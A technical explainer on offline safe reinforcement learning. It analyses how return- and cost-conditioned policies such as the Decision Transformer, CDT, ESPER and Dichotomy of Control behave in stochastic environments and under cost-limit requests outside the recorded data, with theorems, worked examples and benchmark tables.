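In the last row of the table, where each action works 99.9% of the time, the trained policy succeeds only 0.1 percentage points less often than the best one. The main result of the 2025 analysis is a proof that this small gap is not specific to the example.

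Štrupl and colleagues first treat deterministic environments. If the initial policy gives every action some chance, one round of training produces a policy that fulfils every achievable command it can encounter. They then add slight randomness to the environment. After any fixed number of rounds, the policy's success rate approaches the best possible as the environment approaches a deterministic one. The policy itself may still change abruptly, for example by switching between two equally good actions, but the total probability it gives to good actions approaches 1.

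This result covers the Decision Transformer (DT), which amounts to one round in their framework. Brandfonbrener's bound also concerns a single round, while the newer result allows many. For an unlimited number of rounds, Štrupl and colleagues prove near-optimal behaviour in two special cases, one where training episodes can begin from every relevant combination of state and command, and one where each such combination has only one best action. The general case remains open, but they settle it for a modified procedure that mixes a small amount of random action into every new policy, much as the Online Decision Transformer, a version of DT that continues to collect episodes, encourages varied actions. They also give explicit error estimates for these cases, based on how far the environment is from deterministic.

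The analysis suggests that the method works well on simulated robots because there is little randomness in the simulations. How often it will work as well on real tasks depends on how many of them are like the simulations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues think many important tasks meet the method's requirements and call it an excellent practical choice for those, but they doubt it can be a general solution.

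The results are less reassuring for random environments. Štrupl and colleagues computed the success rate after two rounds in two series of environments that approach the same limit from different directions. The success rate changed smoothly when the limit was deterministic but jumped when it was a certain random environment. Such jumps can occur where some transition has a probability of exactly zero, because an arbitrarily small change can then make an impossible event possible. If a simulator leaves out a one-in-a-million event, a policy trained there could therefore have a noticeably different success rate from one trained on the real system. Where every transition has a positive probability, they proved that small changes have small effects after a finite number of rounds, but the resulting policy may still be far from the best.

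The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and training that reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and its network learns from a limited number of episodes, so approximation adds errors beyond those the theorems allow. The size of these errors depends on the amount of data and, again, on coverage.

For a cost limit, the measure of success matters as much as these restrictions. Štrupl and colleagues measure how often the policy fulfils its command exactly, not how bad the outcome is when it fails. In the example with a sure cost of 0.001 and a gamble that almost always costs 1, only the gamble can ever fulfil a command for zero cost, so gambling every time is optimal by their measure.

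## Does imitating safe episodes at least make a policy safer?

A conditioned policy that misses its limit might still be safer than the behaviour policy it learned from. Russo gives the best argument for this. Even in a random environment, where some recorded episodes may have succeeded by luck, a policy that exactly imitates the actions in successful episodes succeeds at least as often as the policy that produced those episodes.

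### Why the success rate cannot fall

Russo calls the method success conditioning. The designer decides which episodes count as successes, for example those with a cost of at most 10. In each state, the new policy takes each action as often as it occurred in the successful episodes that passed through that state. Success can also mean matching one exact requested cost, so an ideal conditioned policy produces that cost at least as often as the behaviour policy did, provided the state includes everything that affects success, such as the cost so far.

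The proof takes a few lines. In a given state, let q(a) be the chance of success after action a if the behaviour policy makes all the later choices. Let v be the average of q(a) over the behaviour policy's own choices. The earlier formula for a conditioned policy then becomes

π(a) = β(a) × q(a) ÷ v.

If the agent follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one, its chance of success is

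Σ β(a) q(a)² ÷ v = v + Var(q) ÷ v,

where Var(q) is the variance of q(a) over the behaviour policy's choices. A variance is never negative, so the chance of success cannot fall. The same argument applies at every later step, so following the new policy throughout cannot undo the gain.

The one-step gain, as a proportion of v, is Var(q) ÷ v². Russo calls this quantity the action-influence because it measures how much the behaviour policy's random choice of action affects the chance of success. It is zero if all the actions succeed equally often, or if the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

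The gain can be tiny. Russo gives the example of a choice between two options that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy picks each half the time and succeeds half the time. Among its successes, 49.5% came from the worse option and 50.5% from the better one. A new policy that imitates those successes picks the options in the same proportions, so its success rate is 0.50005. Always choosing the better option would give 0.505, so the new policy achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

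### How far the policy moves

The action-influence also equals the distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy, if we measure distance with the chi-squared divergence:

distance = Σ (π(a) − β(a))² ÷ β(a).

In the example, each probability changes by 0.005, so the distance is 2 × 0.005² ÷ 0.5 = 0.0001. The success rate also rises by 0.0001 of its original value. Distance, relative one-step gain and action-influence are equal in every state.

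Dividing by β(a) makes the distance grow quickly when a policy favours actions that are rare in the data. If the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 times, a policy within a distance of 1 can take it at most about 1% of the time. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure in reinforcement learning, would allow about 16%.

Russo shows that success conditioning gives the largest improvement possible within a limited distance of the behaviour policy. The improvement here is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the agent still visits the states the behaviour policy visited. The distance is summed over states, weighted by how often successful episodes visit them, and its limit is the action-influence summed with the same weights.

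But nobody chooses that limit in advance, and it can be very large. In the earlier example, where the recorded agent took the safe action one time in a thousand, conditioning on zero cost raises the success rate from about 0.2% to 50%. The distance is about 249.

The equality lets engineers check how much conditioning has changed a policy without running the new one. They can compute the distance between the two policies from their action probabilities on recorded successful episodes. A distance near zero means that conditioning has changed almost nothing. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large-scale training.

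### Imitating actions without the luck

The proof holds in random environments because it compares both policies under the same real conditions. Russo warns against confusing the states visited in successful episodes with those the imitating policy will visit, since the policy cannot reproduce the luck in those episodes.

Suppose a robot crosses a yard where the ground is equally likely to be dry or icy. In the recorded episodes, it avoided an accident on 90% of dry crossings and 10% of icy ones. Nine in ten of the safe episodes therefore took place on dry ground, but a robot that imitates them will meet ice half the time.

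An ideal policy knows the right proportions of actions on ice, however rare the examples. A real network has to learn them from a tenth of its training episodes. Russo bounds the resulting difference in success rate by

√(M × Δ ÷ 2).

Here Δ is the network's excess prediction error on the successful episodes, summed over an episode. M is the largest value, over all states, of how often the ideal imitator visits a state divided by how often successful episodes visited it. (The ratio is inverted in the main text but correct in the proof.) For the icy yard, M is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, so a Δ of 0.01 could change the success rate by up to 16 percentage points. In a deterministic environment, M is 1, and the same Δ could change it by up to 7 points.

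Such errors can easily exceed the gain from imitation. In the example with two nearly equal options, this bound rules out a fall in the success rate only if Δ is below five billionths.

### Two meanings of a safe trip

The robot chose equally often between route A, which usually has no penalty but sometimes has a penalty of 20, and route B, which always has a penalty of 1. Whether imitating safe episodes makes this robot safer depends on how the designer defines success.

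If success means a cost of at most 1, route A succeeds 80% of the time and route B always does. Imitating the successful trips raises the success rate from 90% to 91.1%, lowers the average cost from 2.5 to 2.33, and reduces the share of trips that cost 20 from 10% to 8.9%. The new policy is safer by all three measures, but its average cost is still well above the limit.

If success means a cost of 0, the success rate doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, in line with the theorem, but the average cost rises to 4, as it did when the user requested a cost of 0. The theorem guarantees only that, with exact learning, the event the designer chose will not become rarer, so it does not ensure any particular cost or even a lower average cost.

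The success rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Success is impossible once the accumulated cost exceeds the limit, which violates Russo's assumption that success is still possible from every state. Successful episodes contain no examples of what to do after that point, so the policy has no guidance on how to avoid further harm.

### Thresholds as substitutes for average cost

We can define success so that the average cost cannot rise. Russo describes doing this for returns by scaling each episode's return to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly labeling the episode a success with the scaled return as the probability. A policy's success rate then equals its average scaled return. For the robot, we can label a trip with cost C a success with probability 1 − C/20. Route A then succeeds 80% of the time and route B 95%.

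| Meaning of success | Success rate before | Success rate after | Action-influence | Average cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label, 1 − C/20 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.007 | 2.37 |
| Cost at most 1 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.012 | 2.33 |
| Cost of 0 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1 | 4.00 |

The random label guarantees that exact imitation will not raise the average cost, but here it lowers it slightly less than the threshold of 1 does. Russo treats a threshold as a proxy, a substitute for the quantity the user really cares about, and proves a formula for the tradeoff. For a single decision it is

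gain from the proxy ÷ gain from the random label = √(proxy's action-influence ÷ random label's action-influence) × alignment.

Alignment is the correlation, over the behaviour policy's choices, between how good an action is by the proxy and how good it is by the real objective. With only two routes, it is either 1 or −1. When the proxy is a cost of at most 1, alignment is 1, and the proxy lowers the average cost 1.3 times as much as the random label does. When the proxy is a cost of 0, alignment is −1, because the only route that ever reaches a cost of 0 has the higher average cost. The high action-influence multiplies the harm, and the average cost rises by 11.7 times as much as the random label would have lowered it.

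A larger example in the same paper shows that raising a threshold can help up to a point and then do harm. An agent chooses at random among 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One reliable option averages 0.9 with little variation. The other 99 are gambles that average 0.5, with most rewards close to 0 or 1. Random labels barely help, raising the average reward from 0.504 to 0.507. A threshold of 0.8 separates the options better, since the reliable one exceeds it 92% of the time and a typical gamble about 30%. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option exceeds it only about 1.5% of the time and a typical gamble about 6%, so imitation favours the gambles. Lowering a cost limit can cause the same reversal.

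### Repeating the update

If one round of imitation brings some improvement, a designer might repeat the process by imitating the new policy's successful episodes. Russo left open whether this eventually reaches the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of problems it reaches the best policy that uses only actions the original behaviour policy sometimes took. The restriction applies because the update never introduces a new action.

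For the robot, with success defined as a cost of at most 1, each round multiplies the odds of route B by 1.25.

| Rounds | Trips on route B | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.900 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.911 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.951 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.981 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.998 | 1.03 |

The average cost approaches the limit of 1 but never reaches it. If success means a cost of 0, a single round moves the robot entirely to route A, and further rounds change nothing because the recordings no longer include route B. The resulting policy is the best one for the chosen event, and it has an average cost of 4.

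Convergence can also be slow. With the two nearly equal options, the policy takes 230 rounds to reach the point where it chooses the better one 99% of the time. When each action affects later ones, Brun and Sun can only bound the number of rounds by a power of 1/ε, where ε is the remaining gap from the best achievable value. The exponent depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Standard methods that calculate the value of each action need a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of 1/ε. In longer tasks, every round also requires either new episodes, which offline reinforcement learning rules out, or a new estimate of each action's chance of success, which conditioned policies were meant to avoid.

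### Safer than whom?

The guarantee compares the new policy with the behaviour policy as a whole, which matters when the recordings come from several sources. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, had already proved a similar improvement for a single goal. They also showed that a policy serving many goals can lose more from averaging over them than it gains from reweighting. Upside-down reinforcement learning averages over its commands in the same way. In their two-goal example, the resulting policies earned about 13% less than those that produced the data.

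Suppose a cautious driver and a hurried driver contribute equally to a set of recordings of one bend. The cautious driver always brakes and stays safe 99% of the time, while the hurried driver never brakes and stays safe 50% of the time, so 74.5% of the recorded passages are safe. A policy that imitates only the safe passages brakes 66% of the time and stays safe 83% of the time. It is safer than the recordings but much less safe than the cautious driver.

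CDT's training data also mix different levels of caution, because Liu and colleagues collected them from a learning agent whose cost limit they gradually raised. The recent steps in CDT's input may show how cautious the recorded agent was, which would reduce the averaging.

### What happens on simulated tasks

Imitating safe episodes works better in experiments with simulated robots and cars than in the worst cases. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks with recorded episodes. The benchmark includes one policy that imitates every episode and another that imitates only those within the cost limit. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) reports both policies' average results over three cost limits for each of the benchmark's three groups of tasks.

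| Tasks | Normalized cost, all episodes | Normalized cost, safe episodes | Reward, all episodes | Reward, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BulletGym | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Imitating only safe episodes brings the average cost below the limit in all three groups, though it also lowers the reward. The improvement theorem alone cannot explain such a large drop in cost, because it guarantees only that episodes within the limit will not become rarer.

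Some failures do not show in the group averages. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each of the 38 tasks. The average cost exceeded the limit in 31 tasks when the policy imitated all episodes, and in 7 when it imitated only safe ones. In one driving task, imitating only the safe episodes raised the normalized cost from 1.80 to 3.25. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes exact learning and concerns the success rate, not the average cost.

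These safe-only policies also lack the flexibility that makes a conditioned policy attractive. The designer uses the cost limit to choose which episodes to keep, so every new limit requires retraining.

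## Can a policy be conditioned only on what it controls?

The most direct way to correct for luck is to relabel the recorded episodes. A trip in which the car overtook on the blind bend and met nobody had a cost of 0, but trips with that kind of driving have a higher cost on average. If the designer labels the trip with that average, requesting a low cost no longer leads the policy to overtake there. The cost limit is still an input, so one trained policy could be used with many limits.

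This requires deciding which recorded episodes show the same behaviour. That is obvious when there are two routes, but in most recordings no two episodes are identical, so a learned model has to group them.

### Grouping episodes by behaviour

Paster and colleagues proposed such a method, called ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), alongside their theorem that knowing the outcome must not help to predict the environment. It has four steps:

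1. A clustering network reads each recorded episode from start to finish and assigns it to a group.
2. Two other networks check the groups. One uses the state and the group to predict the agent's action, and the other uses the history, the action and the group to predict the next state. Training adjusts the groups so that they help with the first prediction and not with the second.
3. Another network estimates the average return of each group, and this average replaces the return of every episode in it.
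4. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the states and the new labels.

The clustering network minimizes

action prediction error − w × next-state prediction error,

where w is a weight. Meanwhile, the next-state predictor trains to reduce its own error, which makes this an adversarial loss: the clustering network does well only if a predictor working against it gains nothing from the groups. The action term is needed because a single group containing every episode would also give nothing away about the environment. Every episode would then have the same label, and the policy would simply copy the recorded behaviour.

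In the gambling game, grouping by return would put the sure payments together with the winning gambles. The adversarial loss penalizes this because the group would then reveal that a gamble had won. Grouping by action avoids the penalty. The average return is then 1 for the sure action, −2.5 for the first gamble and also negative for the second, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the sure action.

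Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a return-conditioned policy and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) on three games. The scores below are average returns, which in the game 2048 equal the share of games won.

| Game | ESPER | Return-conditioned | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | 1.0 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.7 |

ESPER matched CQL in the gambling game and beat it in the two larger games, even though CQL estimates average returns and so should not credit actions for lucky outcomes either. But all three games have a few discrete moves, and none has a separate safety cost.

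### Describing the future without its luck

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER's adversary predicts states but not rewards, so it can miss luck that affects only the reward. They also point out that two groups with very different behaviour can have the same average return. The policy then receives the same input for both and blends them.

Blending can be dangerous for a robot. *CORMA* (2026) describes the standard CDT policy as outputting a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on one action. Suppose half the recorded episodes steer around an obstacle to the left, at −1, and half to the right, at +1, with the same average cost. The best-fitting bell curve is centred on 0, which steers the robot straight at the obstacle. A policy that could represent both options exactly, and remember which one it had chosen, would have the same average cost as the recordings.

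Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control (DoC), replaces the groups with a learned description of what happens next, written z. In most of their experiments, z consists of 128 numbers that a network computes from the next 20 steps of a recorded episode. The policy learns to predict each action from the history, the current state and z, under two constraints:

I(next state; z | history, action) = 0,

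I(reward; z | history, action) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. The description may therefore reveal what the agent will do, but not how the environment will respond.

In practice, training adds a penalty for violating the constraints. A scoring network learns to use z to distinguish the actual reward and next state from others drawn at random from the data. The penalty on z increases as the network gets better at this.

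Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty, which limits the total information in z. A strong penalty removes information about the agent's actions, while a weak one leaves in information about luck.

A user cannot type in a description, because it is 128 numbers with no obvious meaning. Instead, when the policy is in use, DoC samples many descriptions that are plausible from the starting state, predicts the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest prediction. In the earlier example, where the recorded agent chose the good action only 10% of the time, the descriptions separate the two actions. The predicted return is 0.9 for the good action and 0.1 for the other, so the policy always chooses the good one.

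The average return the policy earns with z is guaranteed to equal the average return predicted for z. The guarantee assumes that the recordings and the real environment follow the same probabilities, that the constraints hold exactly and that the networks learn without error.

Yang and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment:

- In the choice between two actions, DoC came close to the best possible average at every setting.
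- In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. Each dataset had 100 episodes, and the experimenters replaced 30%, 50% or 70% of the recorded agent's choices with random actions. At 30%, DoC and the Decision Transformer (DT) did about equally well. At 50%, DoC pulled ahead. At 70%, DT was hardly better than plain imitation, while DoC still performed reasonably.
- On simulated robots with random disturbances added to their actions, DoC generally beat DT, most clearly on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

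Falling into a hole is a safety failure in the ordinary sense, but FrozenLake records it only as a missed reward. The user cannot specify how often the agent may fall.

### What an expected cost promises

The same idea applies to cost. In the robot example, route A has a cost of 0 on 80% of trips and 20 on the rest, and route B always has a cost of 1. If the designer labels each trip with its route's average cost, every trip on A has the label 4 and every trip on B has the label 1.

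| Requested average | Route taken | Average cost | Trips above the request | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | none | 1 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 20% | 20 |

Both requests are now met on average. No trip is labeled 0 any more, which is correct because neither route can average 0. If someone requested 0 anyway, the network's behavior would depend on how it extrapolates.

The request for 4 doesn't limit the cost of the worst trips, and one trip in five costs five times the requested amount. Longer episodes don't remove the problem. If an episode consists of ten trips and the user requests an average total of 40, the robot takes route A every time. The total cost averages 40, but about 32% of episodes cost more than that, and 12% cost at least 80.

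An average also hides differences between behaviours. Suppose a third route, C, always costs 4. Trips on A and C now have the same label, so a user who requests 4 may get either one. If the two routes are equally common in the data, 10% of the user's trips will cost 20. Always taking C would avoid these trips at the same average cost.

CDT's running subtraction no longer works either. Suppose the user requests an average total of 13 over ten trips, which corresponds to one trip on A and nine on B. If the robot takes A first and has no accident, subtracting the actual cost of 0 leaves 13, although the nine remaining trips on B will cost only 9. If it has an accident, subtracting the actual cost of 20 leaves −7. The program should instead subtract 4, the expected cost of the trip, whatever happened. This leaves 9, which matches the nine trips on B, but the policy does not become more careful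 after an accident.

A designer who wants to protect single episodes could use worst-case labels. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* replaces expected returns with worst-case returns. Doing the same for cost would label route A with 20 and route B with 1, so a request for 4 would no longer match route A. But it would also rule out A for an operator willing to accept an occasional bad trip, and the label would not reflect a rare disaster missing from the recordings.

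DoC's proof suggests another solution. It shows that, under the same assumptions, the policy's episodes match the full distribution of the recorded episodes with description z, not just their average. A designer could therefore look for descriptions where at least 95% of the recorded episodes stayed within the cost limit, and choose the one with the highest average return. The constraints would have to cover costs as well as rewards. The designer would use the cost limit to choose the description, and the policy would never receive the limit.

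Like Paster and colleagues' theorem, this requires a policy with access to the whole episode so far. Yang and colleagues also prove a version for policies that use only the current state, but it guarantees only the average. Suppose every recorded episode with a given description has one risky action, with a cost of 1, and one safe action, with a cost of 0, in either order with equal probability. The total cost is always 1. A policy with no record of its first action picks both actions at random, so its average total is still 1, but a quarter of its episodes have a total of 2.

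### Errors that the recordings do not reveal

These methods depend on a learned model to separate behaviour from luck, and a small error in that model can cause a large error in cost. Suppose the clustering network splits the trips on route A into two equal groups, even though the robot behaved the same way in both. In one group 90% of trips cost 0, and in the other 70% do, so the average costs are 2 and 6. A user who requests an average cost of 2 then sends the robot down route A, where the actual average is 4.

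The adversary might easily fail to detect this. Its best prediction for a trip on A is a cost of 0, which is correct 80% of the time with or without the group. The group improves only its estimated probabilities. It provides about 0.05 bits of information about the outcome, out of 0.72 bits of uncertainty, which is enough to double the cost.

Checking the labels against new recordings won't reveal the error, because the clustering network is given each episode's outcome before assigning it to a group. If it sorts new recordings in the same way, the first group will again have an average cost of 2. To find the error, an engineer has to train a better adversary or run the policy. A low adversarial score during training may mean that the groups don't depend on luck, or that the adversary was too weak to detect it.

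Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) come closest to an outside safety test in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*. They trained several methods on 30 hours of simulated driving by an autopilot. The other cars varied in speed and in how far their drivers could see, and the agent could not observe these traits. The infraction score measures how well a policy avoids collisions and traffic violations, and higher is better.

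| Method | Infraction score, familiar town | Infraction score, new town |
|---|---|---|
| DT | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| ESPER | 56.2 | 46.9 |
| DoC | 60.3 | 51.5 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 68.4 | 62.6 |
| UNREST (Li and colleagues' method) | 70.2 | 62.9 |
| Autopilot that produced the data | 82.8 | 77.5 |

ESPER was no safer than the method it was meant to fix, and DoC was only slightly safer. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations of about 1 to 6 points). Implicit Q-Learning, a standard method that estimates the value of actions, did much better than either. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra models fail to learn from long, complicated driving episodes. This is plausible, but they ran ESPER with default settings from another project, and careful tuning might have improved it. No method in the table received a cost limit, and collisions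 and violations only reduced the reward.

The same paper compares the methods on simulated robots, using a scale on which 100 is roughly expert performance. On three tasks with added randomness, DT averaged 84, ESPER 89 and DoC 93. On nine mostly deterministic tasks, DT averaged 75, ESPER 64 and DoC about 70. These nine tasks involve almost no luck for ESPER and DoC to remove, so ideal versions of both should score no lower than DT. Their lower scores probably come from errors in the extra models, although the deterministic results are from different papers and are only roughly comparable.

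### Other ways to remove luck

UNREST trains two networks to predict the return, one with access to the latest state and one without. If their predictions differ sharply, the environment has just changed in a way that affects the return, and UNREST marks that moment as uncertain. Elsewhere, the policy's main input is the return up to the next uncertain stretch, which depends less on luck than the return for the whole trip.

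During uncertain stretches, UNREST replaces this input with a blank, and the policy imitates the recorded driver. This is sensible if the driver was careful. But if the input were a user's cost limit, it would have little influence at busy junctions and changing traffic lights, where it matters most. The policy always receives a coarse version of the total return, but removing that made little difference to the driving.

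A policy can also avoid relying on luck by estimating averages directly. ACT, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, replaces the return with learned value estimates, which average over what the environment might do. Its infraction score in the familiar town of the driving test was 61.8, slightly above DoC's. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to search over short sequences of actions, averaging over the possible results of each. On twelve datasets from simulated robots with random disturbances, this planner averaged 68.6, compared with 61.5 for CQL. It looks for the highest expected return, so the user can't request a particular return. The experiments don't include ESPER or DoC.

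Some newer methods address a different weakness but do not correct for luck. The method in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) conditions the policy on the highest return recorded from each state the agent reaches. This helps the policy combine good parts of different episodes, but the highest recorded return may have been due to luck.

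Work on cost limits has mostly kept the original labels. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its policy the plain sum of the costs that followed each recorded step, as CDT does. Bai and colleagues do the same, but they also give more weight in training to episodes that combine high return with low cost. In a random environment, this weighting favours lucky episodes.

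No published study appears to have tested, even in simulation, whether ESPER or DoC can keep a policy's separate safety cost within a user-set limit on average.

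## What happens when the request lies outside the data?

Correcting the labels for luck does not add behaviour that is missing from the recordings. Suppose every recorded trip of a delivery robot had a cost between 8 and 70, and a new operator sets the cost limit at 3. The network will accept this limit and produce an action, just as it would for a limit of 30.

### Three kinds of unsupported request

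The recordings can fail to support a request in three ways:

- Unrecorded value: no episode had the requested cost or return. The value may lie beyond the range of the data, like the limit of 3, or in a gap within it.
- Rare value: some episodes had the requested value, but too few to learn from.
- Unrecorded pair: some episodes had the requested return and others had the requested cost, but none had both.

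If the requested value z never followed the state s in the recordings, the formula for the conditioned policy gives zero divided by zero and is undefined. The same happens when z stands for a pair of values and that pair never followed s. The network still produces an action, but the action depends on how the network generalizes from other requests, so two networks that fit the recordings equally well can respond differently.

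In the two-route robot example, the recorded costs were 0 and 20 on route A and 1 on route B. If the user requests a cost of 0.5, one network might treat the request as halfway between 0 (route A) and 1 (route B) and choose each route half the time. Its average cost would be 2.5, five times the request. Another network might always choose route B and average 1. The recordings give no reason to prefer either network.

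No policy could have met the requested limit of 0.5, because the two routes have average costs of 4 and 1. Some methods can detect such cases. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) estimate the lowest average cost that any policy could achieve after each action, and their agent may take an action only if this estimate is within what remains of the cost limit. Neither route would qualify here, so the operator could learn that the limit is impossible, which a conditioned policy would not reveal. But the estimates also come from recordings, so they can be wrong where data are scarce.

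### How much data a rare request needs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example in which a useful request is extremely rare, even though the environment has no randomness. Defining reward as 1 minus cost, as before, makes the example easier to compare with a cost limit.

An episode has H steps. The first step costs 1 and takes the agent onto a good road or a bad road. After that, each careful step costs 0 on the good road and 0.5 on the bad road, until the agent takes a careless step. That step and every later step cost 1. The agent that produced the data took each road half the time. At each step it was careful with probability 0.1 on the good road and 0.5 on the bad road.

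Driving carefully for all 20 steps has a cost of 1 on the good road and 10.5 on the bad road. Suppose the user requests a cost of 15. Meeting that request on the good road takes 5 careful steps in a row, which has a probability of about 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. On the bad road it takes 10 careful steps, which has a probability of about 0.5^10, or one in 1,000. The policy therefore chooses the bad road dozens of times more often than the good one. If the user lowers the requested cost to 11, it chooses the bad road thousands of times more often.

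Only a request of 10 or less leads to the good road, because the bad road always has a higher cost. But an episode with a cost that low needs at least ten careful steps in a row on the good road, so any particular cost in this range appears in at most one recorded episode in 20 billion. In general, the user needs about 10^(H/2) episodes before the data contain a useful example. A method that estimates the value of each action needs far less data, because it can learn from single steps, and about one episode in 20 includes a careful step on the good road.

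Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a bound for networks that learn from limited data. It compares the trained policy with the ideal conditioned policy given the same request:

loss of return ≤ (V ÷ α) × H² × √(2L).

L is the network's average error in predicting the recorded actions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. V is the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy visits a state and how often the recorded agent visited it. As before, the loss of return is the extra cost.

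The bound contains 1/α because training averages the error over all the recorded outcomes. If only one episode in 1,000 had the requested cost, the network could be badly wrong about that request and still have a low average error.

Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/4), where N is the number of episodes, so halving that part takes 16 times as many episodes. If a request is ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is unavoidable, so real networks may need less data. Another part of the bound reflects the network's limited ability to represent the right policy, and more data does not reduce it.

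The coverage α in this bound must hold in every state, whereas the bound for randomness required it only at the start. A request that is common at the start can become rare during an episode. For example, many recorded trips may have a total cost of 10, but few may have a cost of 9 in the first half and 1 in the second. A robot that has used 9 of its allowed 10 by the halfway point has to rely on those few trips.

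The same paper tests how rare returns affect real networks. A simulated point moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle. The point earns 1 per step in the goal, loses 1 per step in a ring around it, and earns 0 elsewhere. The recorded agent wandered at random with a drift towards one corner. Episodes that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare. Neither the Decision Transformer (DT) nor RvS, the simpler network of Emmons and colleagues, learned to earn a positive return. Both did well on the same recorded movements when the reward instead increased gradually towards the goal. The data contained the movements needed to reach the goal, but few episodes had a return that identified those episodes as good.

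### Why safe and successful episodes are scarce

Episodes that combine very low cost with good performance are often the rarest in a dataset. If driving fast causes violations, the fastest episodes tend to have high costs and the safest ones tend to be slow. The joint coverage in Bai and colleagues' bound can then be zero, or far smaller than it would be if cost and return were unrelated.

Before training the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), Liu and colleagues evened out their data. They divided the plot of return against cost into a grid, kept a fixed number of episodes from each cell and discarded the rest. This gives rare outcomes more weight, but it cannot fill an empty cell. An operator who trains on raw recordings will probably have less even coverage than CDT had in these tests.

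Users can easily request a return and cost pair that isn't in the data by accident. With DT, users commonly request a very high return to get the best performance from the policy. With CDT, that request may conflict with the cost limit, and Liu and colleagues point out that it is then hard to tell whether the policy will fall short of the return or exceed the limit.

"Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning" tests requests outside the data by holding the requested cost fixed and raising the requested return. In a version of the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trained without relabelled episodes, the actual return rose and then levelled off, but the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. The full version stayed within the limit. Its relabelled episodes link impossible pairs of return and cost to safe recorded actions. Without relabelling, a user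 can therefore cause a violation by changing only the requested return.

*CORMA* describes two newer tests of a CDT that takes a separate cost-to-go as input for each of two or three limits. The limits cover collisions or boundary crossings, driving too fast and, in most tasks, driving too slowly. In one test, the experimenters removed every episode that met all the limits, so the policy had to combine safe behaviour from different episodes. In the other, they requested combinations of limits that differed slightly from those in the data. The table shows the normalized cost for the limit the policy broke by the most, averaged over the tasks that have results from both before and after the change.

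| Change | Tasks | Normalized cost before | Normalized cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that met all limits removed | 10 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| Limits slightly different from those in the data | 8 | 1.44 | 1.89 |

The policy already broke its limits on average before either change, so missing data cannot be the only cause. But both changes made the violations worse. In the second test, the limits moved by an average of at most 5%, and no single limit moved by more than about 9%. Normalized cost is divided by the limit, but slightly smaller limits cannot explain its 31% rise. In one drone task, the violations grew as the experimenters shifted the limits by larger amounts, up to 15%. Some limits became stricter and others looser, and the results do not separate the effects of the two.

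The new method in the same paper kept within every limit in both tests, with an average normalized cost of 0.97. Separate networks predict a return that is compatible with each limit, and the method combines their predictions instead of using a return requested by the user. When the experimenters removed this part, the average cost rose to 1.27 in the first test and 1.48 in the second, which suggests that an unsuitable requested return accounts for many of the violations.

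### Asking for more cost, and asking for less

Liu and colleagues also varied the requested cost while holding the requested return fixed. They compared CDT with a plain cloning policy, which imitates the recorded actions using only the current state and the requested cost.

Within the range of the data, CDT's actual cost followed the request closely and stayed below it. When the request exceeded the largest recorded cost, the actual cost levelled off. The cloning policy also adapted to some extent within the data. Beyond that range, its cost rose sharply in Car-Run, where a simulated car drives fast between two boundaries, and its return fell in the other tasks.

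This is good evidence that CDT can interpolate between recorded costs on these tasks. The levelling off is less informative about safety, because requesting a higher cost than any in the data is harmless. If the user allows a cost of 100 and the policy levels off at the largest recorded cost, 70, it is still within the limit. But a policy that levels off at a smallest recorded cost of 8 when the user allows only 3 exceeds the limit, with a normalized cost of about 2.7.

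A limit of 3 would also lie outside the range for which Liu and colleagues promise adaptation. Their relabelled episodes start with costs from the recorded range, so the network trains on lower values only later in an episode, as the cost-to-go runs down. If a robot's recorded trips all cost at least 8, its network will have trained on a cost-to-go of 3 only at points where the robot had already incurred some cost. The actions it learned for those points may be wrong for the beginning of a trip.

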